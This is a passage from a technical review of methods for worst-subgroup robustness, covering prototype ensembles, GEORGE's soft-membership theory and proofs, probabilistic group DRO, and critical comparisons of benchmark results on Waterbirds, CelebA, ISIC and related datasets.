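Some recent methods skip the retraining and keep the first network's embeddings. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) also drops the clusters. It argues that a single classifier tends to follow the common subclasses, and that several classifiers forced to differ are likely to include some that work for the rare ones.

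Their method first trains a network with ERM and freezes everything except the last layer. It replaces that layer with $N$ small classifiers, each of which has one prototype per class, a point in the embedding space that training can move. For an example with embedding $h$, a classifier with prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$ gives class $y$ the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-D(h,\,p_y)}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{-D(h,\,p_c)}}, \qquad D(h, p) = |s| \left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} - \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert} \right\rVert$$

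where $s$ is a scale that the classifier learns. The nearest prototype therefore determines the predicted class, and the length of the embedding has no effect. The final prediction averages the probabilities from all $N$ classifiers.

Left alone, the classifiers would all learn much the same prototypes. To and colleagues train them one after another, with the earlier ones fixed, and add a penalty to the loss of the $n$-th classifier:

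$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPS}} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{\left|\langle p_i^{(c)}, p_j^{(c)} \rangle\right|}{n\,d}$$

The inner product $\langle p_i^{(c)}, p_j^{(c)} \rangle$ compares the class-$c$ prototypes of classifiers $i$ and $j$, both among the first $n$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The penalty is zero when the prototypes of a class are perpendicular. Each classifier also trains on a different random, class-balanced subset of held-out validation data, which makes the classifiers differ further.

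The method needs no subclass labels, although To and colleagues recommend using them to balance the subsets if they exist. It also has no worst-group objective, so a mislabelled group can't dominate training as it can in group DRO. They tested it on nine datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA, NICO++ and CivilComments, and report that it often beats the previous best worst-subclass accuracy. On Waterbirds, the images nearest to the different landbird prototypes showed recognizable themes, such as birds on land and birds in water, which the researchers named by hand.

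The method doesn't guarantee that any prototype will settle on a rare subclass, and if only one does, averaging can cancel the benefit. If one of ten classifiers gives a waterbird on land a 0.95 probability of being a waterbird and the other nine give it 0.4, the average is 0.455 and the prediction is wrong. The Waterbirds test is also weak if To and colleagues kept the usual balanced validation set, because any new last layer trained on that set would rely less on the background, as in the ExMap comparison.

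## Soft cluster membership and what can be proved

GEORGE assigns each training example to exactly one cluster. When two subclasses overlap in the feature space, this misplaces some examples, even with unlimited data. Sohoni and colleagues therefore base their theory on soft membership, in which each example counts partly toward every subclass of its class. Under strong assumptions, they prove that training with soft membership approaches the best possible worst-subclass risk at the same rate as training with true subclass labels.

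### Weights from densities

Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability density of subclass $c$ at the point $x$, and $p(x \mid \text{class})$ the density of the whole class there. Example $x$ counts toward subclass $c$ with the weight

$$w(x, c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid \text{class})}$$

The weight is above 1 exactly where the subclass is denser than its class as a whole. If $\pi_c$ is the subclass's share of its class, then $\pi_c\, w(x,c)$ is the probability that an example at $x$ belongs to $c$, which is the $r_{ij}$ that a Gaussian mixture computes during fitting. Since this probability can't exceed 1, the weight can't exceed $1/\pi_c$.

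The two clouds of waterbirds in the earlier example have standard deviation 1 and centres 4 units apart. At a point 2.5 units from the centre of the water cloud and 1.5 from the centre of the land cloud, the water density is 0.0175 and the land density is 0.1295. If birds on land are 5% of the class, the class density at that point is $0.95 \times 0.0175 + 0.05 \times 0.1295 = 0.0231$, so the weights are $0.0175/0.0231 = 0.76$ for water and $0.1295/0.0231 = 5.6$ for land.

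| Distance from the water centre | Weight toward water | Weight toward land | Probability of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.0004 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 2.5 | 0.76 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 14.8 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.007 | 19.9 | 99% |

GEORGE would assign the image at 2.5 to the water cluster, so the image would have no effect on the land cluster's loss. With soft membership, the image has a large effect on the land subclass, because that subclass is so small that a 28% chance of one more member matters.

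Hard assignment can also give the wrong loss for a whole subclass. Suppose two equally common subclasses, A and B, have centres 2 units apart, and a classifier misclassifies exactly the examples closer to B's centre. Its error rate is 16% on A and 84% on B. A clustering algorithm that cuts halfway between the centres produces clusters with error rates of 0% and 100%, and more data would not change these figures. The weighted average gives the correct 16% and 84%.

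### The weighted loss when the densities are known

Lemma 1 concerns the case in which someone knows the densities exactly. For a subclass $c$ in a class with $n_y$ training examples, the weighted loss is

$$\tilde R_c(f) = \frac{1}{n_y} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} w(x_i, c)\; \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

By the lemma, this is an unbiased estimate of the true subclass loss $R_c(f)$, with error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The formula uses no subclass labels.

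The first part takes one line. The examples come from the class density, so the expected value of each term is

$$\int \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid \text{class})}\; \ell(f(x), y)\; p(x \mid \text{class})\, dx = \int \ell(f(x), y)\; p(x \mid c)\, dx = R_c(f)$$

The class density cancels, leaving the average loss over the subclass. This is importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another.

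The second part holds because the estimate is an average of independent terms with bounded weights. If no example has a loss above $M$, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most $M/\sqrt{\pi_c n_y}$. The product $\pi_c n_y$ is the expected number of examples in the subclass, so the estimate for a rare subclass is noisy even here. For the waterbirds on land it is 56, which gives a bound of $0.13M$. Even with subclass labels for the 56 images, the error would be of the same order.

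### When the densities are estimates

In reality the developer has to estimate the densities from the data, for instance by fitting a Gaussian mixture to each class. Lemma 2 bounds the error of the loss $\hat R_c$ computed with the estimated weights:

$$\left|\hat R_c(f) - R_c(f)\right| \le \frac{3M\varepsilon}{\pi} + \text{a sampling term}$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the density estimates, and $\pi$ is the smallest estimated share of any subclass. The sampling term shrinks as the dataset grows, like the error in Lemma 1, but the other term shrinks only if the density estimates improve.

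The division by $\pi$ comes from the weights. If the estimated class density is slightly off in some region, the weights there no longer cancel the class density exactly, and the mismatch is multiplied by a weight that can be as large as $1/\pi$. A given error therefore affects the rarest subclass most.

With $M = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\pi = 0.05$, the first term is $3 \times 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.6$. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so the lemma hardly restricts the estimate. For a subclass that makes up half of its class, the term would be 0.06. For the 8s in U-MNIST, which make up 1.2% of their class, it would be 2.5, which is no restriction at all. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so in practice $M$ may be well above 1.

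An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is also optimistic for a dataset the size of Waterbirds. Even if the 1,057 waterbirds on water formed a perfect one-dimensional Gaussian, the estimate of its centre would typically be off by 0.03 standard deviations. That error alone moves the density by about 0.01 in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If $\varepsilon$ falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, reducing the term from 0.6 to 0.05 takes 144 times as much data, or about 160,000 waterbirds. The lemma gives an upper limit, so the actual error may be much smaller, but a developer can't use the limit to certify the loss on a rare subclass.

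### The main theorem

Theorem 1 is about the classifier that comes out of training. Let $\hat f$ be the classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ that minimizes the largest estimated subclass loss. Then, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{robust}}(\hat f) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R_{\text{robust}}(f) \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The left side is the excess worst-subclass risk, the amount by which $\hat f$ falls short of the best classifier that the architecture allows. Four times as much data roughly halves the limit on it. Group DRO with the true subclass labels has the same rate.

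The theorem follows quickly from the lemmas. If, for every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$, every estimated subclass loss is within $\delta$ of its true value, then the largest estimated loss is within $\delta$ of the largest true loss. The estimate can understate the largest loss of $\hat f$ by at most $\delta$ and overstate that of the best classifier by at most $\delta$, so the largest true loss of $\hat f$ exceeds the best classifier's by at most $2\delta$. A mixture of Gaussians can be learned with an error $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, so $\delta$ shrinks at the same rate.

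Methods with the same rate can need different amounts of data, because the rate omits constants, one of which contains $1/\pi$. The theorem also compares $\hat f$ only with the best classifier in $\mathcal{F}$, so if a subclass is inherently hard, the excess risk can be zero while worst-subclass accuracy stays low.

### The conditions and GEORGE in practice

The theorem requires that each subclass is Gaussian, that the clustering uses the right feature space and the correct number of subclasses, and that separate samples are used to estimate the densities and to train the classifier. None of these conditions is certain to hold for GEORGE as Sohoni and colleagues ran it.

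Ordinary training does not ensure that embeddings are Gaussian, and on U-MNIST and ISIC, GEORGE clusters two UMAP coordinates whose distribution depends partly on UMAP's layout procedure. If the subclasses are not Gaussian, even the best Gaussian mixture differs from the true densities, so the error $\varepsilon$ and the bound both stop falling at some level. UMAP also computes all the examples' coordinates jointly, so they are not the independent draws that the proofs assume.

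The choice of feature space matters more. In the generative model, the right space is that of the vector $V$ from which the inputs arise, and the first network has to recover it. On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE keeps only the loss component of the embeddings. This breaks the cancellation in Lemma 1, because images at the same distance from the first network's boundary get the same weights even when the second network treats them differently. Suppose a fifth of the waterbirds at some distance are on land, and the second network has a loss of 2 on those and 0.05 on the rest. The weighted loss at that distance is then 0.44 for both subclasses, even if the densities of the loss component are known exactly.

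GEORGE's silhouette search often picks a number of clusters that differs from the number of labelled subclasses. Using too many clusters may do little harm in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The last condition is needed because Lemma 1 assumes the weights are fixed before the examples they apply to are drawn. If the same examples determine both the weights and the loss, the terms of the average are no longer independent. Sohoni and colleagues split the sample in the proof but use all the data for both purposes in practice. This is understandable, since a split would leave about 28 waterbirds on land for each purpose.

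The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimizer $\hat f$. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, because the convergence proof for group DRO covers only convex losses.

### The reviewer's question and the simulation

The NeurIPS reviewer who found the clustering step in Sohoni and colleagues' paper intricate also asked how relevant the theory is in practice. The reviewer wanted a frank discussion, including the main obstacle if the theory wasn't relevant, and suggested testing the convergence in Lemma 1 empirically.

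Sohoni and colleagues responded with a simulation. They generated datasets of different sizes from a mixture of Gaussians with known densities, and computed the weighted loss and the true loss of each subclass. After averaging over several random seeds, they fitted a power of $n$ to the difference, which shrank approximately like $n^{-0.506}$, close to the $n^{-0.5}$ predicted by the lemma.

This confirms Lemma 1 but does little to answer the reviewer's first question. An average of independent, bounded terms has to converge at about this rate, and the simulation used known Gaussian densities, which real data lack. The simulation doesn't show how large $\varepsilon$ is for real embeddings, which is where Lemma 2 becomes weak.

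### Hard assignment in the experiments

The theory also describes a different algorithm from the one used in the experiments. Sohoni and colleagues give a soft version of group DRO in their appendix, but report that hard clustering worked better in preliminary runs, so GEORGE's published results come from hard clusters. The two lemmas and the theorem don't apply to those results.

Soft and hard assignment can weight the same image very differently. In soft group DRO, an example's loss is weighted in proportion to $\sum_c q_c\, w(x,c)$, where $q_c$ is the current weight of subclass $c$. If the two subclasses of waterbirds have equal weight, the image at 2.5 gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.76 + 0.5 \times 5.6 = 3.2$. With hard assignment, it belongs to the water cluster and gets a weight of $0.5/0.95 = 0.53$, a sixth as much.

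Soft weights should do better if the probabilities are accurate. They may have done worse partly because the density estimates are least accurate where the clusters meet, since few examples lie there, and soft weights depend heavily on those estimates. Hard clusters also exaggerate differences in loss, as the example with subclasses A and B showed. This makes them worse for estimating loss, but it may help training if it puts more weight on the examples that the first network got wrong.

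### Probabilistic group DRO

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, came to soft membership from another direction. Some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water, so even a careful annotator could not give them a single correct label. Their method estimates the probability $Q_{ig}$ that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and minimizes

$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{ig}\; \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{ig}$$

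The first term is nearly the same as the weighted loss in Lemma 1, since dividing a membership probability by the group's share gives $w$. The second is the group-size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, with the group's expected size in place of a count. When every membership probability is 0 or 1, the method reduces to ordinary group DRO.

Ghosal and Li get the probabilities from a network rather than from clusters. They train it to predict the spurious attribute, such as the background, using validation images labelled with that attribute. In one variant, the network also learns from unlabelled images. In another, they use CLIP without further training and compare each image with a short text for each value of the attribute, such as "male" and "female". Unlike GEORGE, all three methods require someone to name the attribute first.

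The table gives worst-subclass accuracy for group DRO with hard and soft labels from each kind of predictor.

| Source of the group labels | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 5% of that set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Validation set and unlabelled images | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
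| 5% of that set and unlabelled images | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| CLIP | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Soft labels beat hard labels in nine of the ten comparisons and tie in the other, with an average gain of 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, every gain is more than twice the standard deviation that Ghosal and Li report for soft labels over three runs (0.5 to 0.8 points). The evidence is weaker on CelebA, where the gains are at most 1.9 points and the standard deviations are about 1 point. In the two rows with unlabelled images, the hard-label results match figures that Ghosal and Li quote from an earlier paper, so differences in training setup may account for part of the gain there.

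With true labels for only the validation set, soft labels matched group DRO that had true labels for the whole training set. Group DRO scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA.

Ghosal and Li explain the advantage of soft labels with a small artificial dataset of 4,000 points. It has two features, one that determines the class and a less noisy one that agrees with the class 95% of the time. They trained a group predictor on 100 labelled points and used its output to label the rest. The predictor was uncertain about many minority points, and hard labels put some points in the wrong group. These mistakes matter because each minority group has 100 points and each majority group 1,900, so a majority point placed in a minority group counts 19 times as much toward that group's average loss as it would in its own. With soft labels, an uncertain point counts only partly toward a group's loss,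 and the resulting classifier relied more on the feature that determines the class.

These results don't contradict the preference for hard clusters in GEORGE, because the labels were much better to begin with. CLIP was the weakest predictor on waterbirds on land, but it recognized 47 of the 56. It wrongly put about 18 waterbirds on water (1.7%) in the land group, so about 72% of that group was correct, compared with about 19% of GEORGE's best cluster for that subclass. A soft label can express doubt about an image near the border between two groups, but it can't correct a cluster based on the wrong distinction.

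A later comparison had mixed results. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, changed the test data so that the rare group looked different from the one in training. On CelebA, for example, the blond men wore glasses only in the test images. On coloured MNIST, the rare group's digits were rotated by 90 degrees in the validation and test images. The hard method in the table is the earlier one that also learns from unlabelled images. All figures are worst-subclass accuracies over three runs.

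| Method | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.6% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| Hard labels | 70.0% | 58.6% | 27.4% |
| Soft labels (Ghosal and Li's method) | 64.3% | 66.7% | 16.1% |
| Soft labels learned during training | 71.7% | 76.7% | 68.2% |

Soft labels beat hard labels by 8 points on CelebA but lost by 6 and 11 points on the other two datasets. Both did worse than ERM on CivilComments. The two methods train their group predictors differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softness.

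The last row is Shen and colleagues' method. It adjusts the soft labels so that a classifier trained on them has a low worst-group loss on a small validation set with true group labels, rather than training the group predictor to be accurate. It also penalizes predicted group sizes that differ from the real ones. Much of the gain probably comes from training directly on those labelled examples. A simpler version, without the penalty and with the reweighting strength fixed in advance, already reached 66.2% on CivilComments.

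## How much worst-subclass accuracy improves

GEORGE raised worst-subclass accuracy on three of its four test datasets. On those three, it closed 27% to 62% of the gap between ERM and oracle group DRO. Sohoni and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds per dataset, or five on CelebA. The table gives means with 95% confidence intervals, and the ISIC rows are AUCs.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | GEORGE | Oracle group DRO |
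|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst subclass | 63.3% ±1.6 | 76.2% ±2.0 | 90.7% ±0.4 |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.3% ±0.1 | 95.7% ±0.5 | 92.7% ±0.4 |
| U-MNIST, worst subclass | 93.9% ±0.6 | 95.7% ±0.6 | 96.8% ±0.4 |
| U-MNIST, average | 98.7% ±0.1 | 98.1% ±0.3 | 98.0% ±0.3 |
| CelebA, worst subclass | 40.3% ±2.3 | 53.7% ±1.3 | 89.3% ±0.9 |
| CelebA, average | 95.7% ±0.0 | 94.6% ±0.2 | 92.8% ±0.1 |
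| ISIC, benign without a patch | 0.922 ±0.003 | 0.912 ±0.005 | 0.923 ±0.003 |
| ISIC, benign and biopsied | 0.875 ±0.005 | 0.876 ±0.006 | 0.875 ±0.004 |
| ISIC, all images | 0.957 ±0.002 | 0.927 ±0.008 | 0.933 ±0.005 |

The intervals describe uncertainty about the mean, and single runs vary more. The ± figure is 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of runs, so GEORGE's ±2.0 over ten runs on Waterbirds implies a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If the runs are normally distributed, about one in six has a worst-subclass accuracy below 73%. The factor of 1.96 is also too small for so few runs. For the five runs on CelebA it should be 2.78, which would make the intervals about 40% wider, but the gain of 13.4 points would still be far larger than the uncertainty.

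### The cost in average accuracy

GEORGE lost 1.6 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds, 1.1 on CelebA and 0.6 on U-MNIST. Oracle group DRO lost more on Waterbirds (4.6 points) and CelebA (2.9). On ISIC, GEORGE's overall AUC fell by 0.030 with no gain on either subclass.

These drops in overall accuracy are much smaller than the gains in worst-subclass accuracy, but they apply to far more images. Of 10,000 new images with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, about 117 would show a waterbird on land. If that is the worst subclass, GEORGE's gain of 12.9 points means about 15 fewer errors on those images. Over all 10,000 images, GEORGE would make about 160 more errors than ERM.

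The comparison reverses if the four Waterbirds subclasses are equally common. The mean of their accuracies was 83.8% for ERM and 86.7% for GEORGE, so GEORGE would make about 290 fewer errors on 10,000 images split evenly among them. The improvement came from the worst subclass, as the average over the other three was 90.6% under ERM and 90.2% under GEORGE. On U-MNIST, mean accuracy over the ten digits fell from 98.2% to 97.9%, although accuracy on the worst digit rose.

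### Two claims of 22

In their abstract, Sohoni and colleagues claim a gain of "up to 22 percentage points", which is larger than any in the table. It comes from the Waterbirds run with the unreweighted validation set, where ERM reached 60.7% and GEORGE reached 83.3%. The gain is larger there partly because ERM did 2.6 points worse than with the reweighted set.

They also report that, averaged over the four datasets, GEORGE reduces the worst-subclass error rate by 22% and oracle group DRO reduces it by 51%, both in relative terms. GEORGE's reductions were 35% on Waterbirds, 30% on U-MNIST, 22% on CelebA and 1% on ISIC, where the error is one minus the AUC. The ISIC figure is for the biopsied images. On the images without a patch, GEORGE's error rose by 13%, which would lower the average reduction to 19% if used instead. The oracle's 51% agrees with a Waterbirds accuracy of 90.7%, the value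 that Garg and colleagues list for group DRO.

### Group DRO with uninformative groups

On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE's second network differs from the ERM baseline in its much stronger weight decay, lower learning rate and group-size adjustment, as well as its use of clusters. To isolate the effect of the clusters, Sohoni and colleagues ran group DRO with two kinds of group that carry no information about the subclasses. One control used the two classes as groups. The other divided each class at random into groups of the same sizes as the true subclasses. A developer couldn't run the second control in practice, because the sizes would be unknown. On every dataset except ISIC, both controls used the same training settings as GEORGE.

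GEORGE did worse than both controls on CelebA. Strong regularization alone doesn't explain this, since Sagawa and colleagues found that it lowered ERM's accuracy on CelebA's worst subclass.

The more likely cause is class imbalance. Blond faces make up 15% of the training images, and blond men are the worst subclass. Group DRO on the two classes gives the blond class more weight whenever its loss is higher. The network then predicts "blond" more often, so it classifies more blond men correctly even if it still relies on the sex of the face. Random groups have a similar effect through the group-size adjustment. With the CelebA setting of $C=3$, the adjustment adds 0.08 to the loss of a random group of 1,387 blond faces and only 0.01 to the loss of each non-blond group.

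GEORGE also gives more weight to the blond class, but it splits the non-blond class by loss as well. The high-loss part probably contains many women with light brown hair. Group DRO may shift weight to them and make the network less likely to predict "blond", which would explain why GEORGE did worse than the controls.

Seo and colleagues' class-weighting control is independent evidence for the role of class imbalance. It gained 12.6 points over ERM on hair colour, nearly the same as GEORGE's 13.4 in the original paper, although the networks differ.

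Their results on 26 CelebA attributes show where the clusters add something. Class weighting beat GEORGE on 17 of them, by wide margins on some:

| Attribute to predict | ERM | Class weighting | GEORGE | Oracle group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 36.6% | 85.4% | 62.0% | 87.7% |
| Blurry | 45.7% | 82.3% | 62.2% | 82.1% |
| Grey hair | 42.5% | 80.0% | 67.2% | 88.6% |
| Wearing earrings | 26.3% | 47.2% | 52.7% | 75.2% |
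| Wearing lipstick | 31.4% | 27.7% | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Heavy makeup | 17.4% | 28.9% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

For pale skin, blurry images and grey hair, class weighting alone recovers most of the gain that the true labels give. For lipstick, class weighting doesn't help and GEORGE gains almost 20 points, so the clusters must supply useful information there. Heavy makeup is one of only two tasks on which GEORGE does worse than ERM.

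U-MNIST is the cleanest test of GEORGE's groups because all the methods used the same weight decay and learning rate and no group-size adjustment, and the two classes are similar in size. GEORGE gained 1.8 points there. The test set has about a thousand 8s, so if 8 is the digit with the lowest accuracy, the gain is about 18 more 8s classified correctly.

### Why GEORGE did not help on ISIC

On ISIC, even the true subclass labels didn't help. Oracle group DRO, which was trained with labels for which benign images had a patch, had an AUC of 0.923 on the images without a patch, compared with 0.922 for ERM. Its training loss on these images was also not much lower than ERM's. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are inherently hard and that the network is too limited to do better on them.

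The evidence is weaker for the biopsied images. The oracle's labels recorded only whether an image had a patch, so its AUC of 0.875 doesn't show how well group DRO could do with biopsy labels. The closest test is GEORGE, which found a cluster of mostly biopsied images in 70% of its runs, but its AUC of 0.876 was no better than the oracle's.

Weak regularization is another possible explanation, since group DRO can't improve on ERM once the network fits every training image. The strongest weight decay that Sohoni and colleagues tried on ISIC was 0.01, compared with 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. A training loss that doesn't fall may mean that the images are too hard or that the loss was already near zero, and the paper doesn't report the loss itself.

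Later results favour inherent hardness over poor clusters as the explanation. Garg and colleagues ran five other published methods on ISIC, along with their own classification trees. The trees had the best AUC on images without a patch (0.924) and on biopsied images (0.880), beating ERM by 0.002 and 0.005. Just Train Twice did much worse than ERM, with 0.862 and 0.827. Poor clusters are unlikely to explain why such different methods all failed to improve much on ERM. However, they all used a ResNet-50, so the results don't show whether a larger network would do better.

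### CelebA and pretrained embeddings

On CelebA, poor clustering limited GEORGE's accuracy on blond men. Oracle group DRO reached 89.3%, so the network can classify them well when it has the right groups, but only about 14% of the images in GEORGE's best cluster for blond men showed men.

Sohoni and colleagues therefore clustered the pretrained BiT embeddings instead. Worst-subclass accuracy rose 33.6 points, from 53.7% to 87.3% (±1.3). The second network and its settings stayed the same, so the whole gain comes from better groups. Average accuracy fell to 91.5%, 4.2 points below ERM and 1.3 below the oracle.

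The BiT network learned to recognize many kinds of object, so its embeddings probably describe a face in more detail than a hair-colour classifier needs.

On the other three datasets, BiT embeddings gave worse results than the ERM embeddings, and their clusters matched the poorly performing subclasses less closely. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that task-specific information matters for these datasets. On U-MNIST, features learned from photographs may describe handwritten digits poorly.

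The 87.3% result therefore shows how well group DRO can work with good clusters, but a developer without subclass labels couldn't count on reaching it, because the silhouette score ranks the ERM embeddings first.

### Other runs of GEORGE and other kinds of task

Other researchers have since run GEORGE, and the table lists their results alongside the original ones to show whether its gains hold up. The last column gives GEORGE's gain over ERM as a share of the oracle's gain.

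| Task | Source of the GEORGE result | ERM | GEORGE | Oracle group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Original paper | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% | 47% |
| Waterbirds | Later run | 60.8% | 75.2% | 86.7% | 56% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Original paper | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 27% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Later run, ResNet-18 | 41.0% | 65.5% | 87.9% | 52% |
| CelebA, average of 26 attributes | Later run, ResNet-18 | 36.8% | 50.4% | 68.0% | 43% |
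| CivilComments (text) | Later run | 46.6% | 59.0% | 69.4% | 54% |
| Coloured MNIST, five classes | Later run | 0.0% | 76.4% | 78.5% | 97% |

The later Waterbirds run and the CivilComments run come from Zeng and colleagues' comparison with GraSP. Seo and colleagues did the later CelebA runs, with a smaller network than the original. GEORGE closed roughly half of the gap in every later run except the one on coloured MNIST. The later hair-colour figure is uncertain because its three runs varied widely. The average over 26 attributes is steadier, and its gain of 13.6 points nearly matches the original gain on CelebA.

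Some of these attributes have very small test groups, so their individual scores are coarse. For predicting whether a person has no beard, three methods had mean scores of exactly 20%, 30% and 40% over three runs. These scores are consistent with a worst subclass of ten images, where each image changes the score by 10 points.

Coloured MNIST is the only task in the table with more than two classes. It groups the ten digits into five pairs, and the classifier has to predict the pair. In training, 99.5% of the images in each class have that class's usual colour. The other 270 images are spread over 20 combinations of class and colour, about 13 per combination. The colours are random in the test set. ERM averaged 20.1% there, which is about what a classifier would score using only the colour.

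This is close to an ideal case for GEORGE, because if the first network relies entirely on colour, it misclassifies exactly the images with an unusual colour, and sorting by correctness recovers them. GEORGE's average accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 90.6% for group DRO with the true labels. Garg and colleagues took these figures from a 2022 paper by Zhang, Sohoni and others, so this is not an independent replication.

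GEORGE does less well when one network is trained on several tasks. Seo and colleagues trained networks to predict two CelebA attributes at once, with a separate last layer for each attribute, and measured mean accuracy over the subclasses. Across six pairs of attributes, GEORGE beat ordinary training on 8 of the 12 scores and scored up to 1.8 points lower on the other four. Their own pseudo-attribute method beat GEORGE on all 12.

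### Later methods on Waterbirds and CelebA

Two papers from 2026 compare many methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. Garg and colleagues include GEORGE, with accuracies copied from the original GEORGE paper, while Wang and colleagues leave it out. Each group ran only its own method on these two datasets and copied the other results, so the rows below come from different training setups.

| Method | Use of true subclass labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
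|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, as Garg and colleagues list it | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| ERM, as Wang and colleagues list it | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| ExMap (clustered heatmaps) | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Validation, for tuning | 88.5% | 88.8% |
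| Deep feature reweighting | Validation, to refit the last layer | 92.1–92.9% | 86.9–88.3% |
| ProME | Validation, to refit the last layer | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7–91.4% | 88.9–89.3% |

A range means the two papers list different values. Correct-n-Contrast (Zhang et al., 2022) builds on Just Train Twice. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the training data and infers groups from the confident mistakes each makes on the other's half.

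GEORGE scores lower than every method in the table except ERM. The label-free methods score 12 to 16 points higher on Waterbirds and 31 to 35 points higher on CelebA. XRM is the most informative comparison because, like GEORGE, it ends with group DRO and needs no subclass labels. On CelebA it scores within half a point of the oracle, which again suggests that GEORGE's weakness is in the groups it finds, not in the retraining.

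The table probably overstates GEORGE's disadvantage on Waterbirds. Its 76.2% figure for GEORGE is copied from the run in which Sohoni and colleagues reweighted the validation set to match the training data. Garg and colleagues describe the validation set as balanced and don't mention reweighting it. If they didn't reweight it, the comparable GEORGE result is 83.3%, and the trees lead by 4.7 points instead of 11.8.

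GEORGE's gain is meaningful only when measured against an ERM network from the same experiments. The two papers' ERM figures for Waterbirds differ by 11.6 points, almost as much as GEORGE's whole gain in its own paper. Comparing GEORGE's 76.2% with the stronger baseline, which comes from a different setup, would suggest a gain of only 1.3 points.

High scores on Waterbirds often depend on the balanced validation set. When Wang and colleagues kept their network's embeddings fixed and refitted the last layer on labelled data, worst-subclass accuracy was 73.8% with a balanced sample of the training set and 92.5% with the validation set. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, and the validation set has more than twice as many. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the difference was only 1.8 points.

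Refitting can also hide how useful the inferred groups were. Wang and colleagues trained four variants of their method on Waterbirds. Worst-subclass accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. One variant had no penalty for differences between the two groups, so the split had almost no influence on its training, but it still reached 90.7% after refitting. Accuracy after refitting the last layer on labelled validation images is therefore a poor measure of how well a method finds hidden subclasses.

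Copying results between papers can also introduce errors. For EIIL on Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues list 87.3% and Wang and colleagues list 78.7%. The first two digits are swapped, so one of the figures is probably a copying error.

On U-MNIST, Garg and colleagues ran most of the other methods themselves, and here GEORGE compares better:

| Method | U-MNIST, worst subclass |
|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | 97.1% |
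| Group DRO with true labels | 96.8% |
| ExMap | 96.7% |
| GEORGE | 95.7% |
| EIIL | 94.0% |
| ERM | 93.9% |
| Neural classification trees | 93.7% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 92.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 92.2% |

The three methods at the bottom start from the first network's mistakes, and all scored below ERM, even though Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast used validation labels for tuning. Without a spurious correlate, those mistakes don't reliably identify the rare digit. GEORGE instead clusters UMAP coordinates on this dataset. The GEORGE, ERM and group DRO results come from the original paper, so differences of about a point may reflect the training setup.

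On the text dataset CivilComments, Wang and colleagues list worst-subclass accuracies of 55.6% for ERM, 70.0% for group DRO with true labels, 72.2% for XRM with group DRO and 78.7% for ProME. GEORGE's 59.0% came from experiments in which ERM scored only 46.6%, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

### Run time

GEORGE takes two to three times as long as ERM. Sohoni and colleagues measured these times in minutes:

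| Dataset | First network | Clustering | Second network | Total, relative to ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST | 9 | 6 | 10 | 2.8 times |
| ISIC | 31 | 2 | 32 | 2.1 times |
| Waterbirds | 90 | 1 | 91 | 2.0 times |
| CelebA | 177 | 17 | 179 | 2.1 times |

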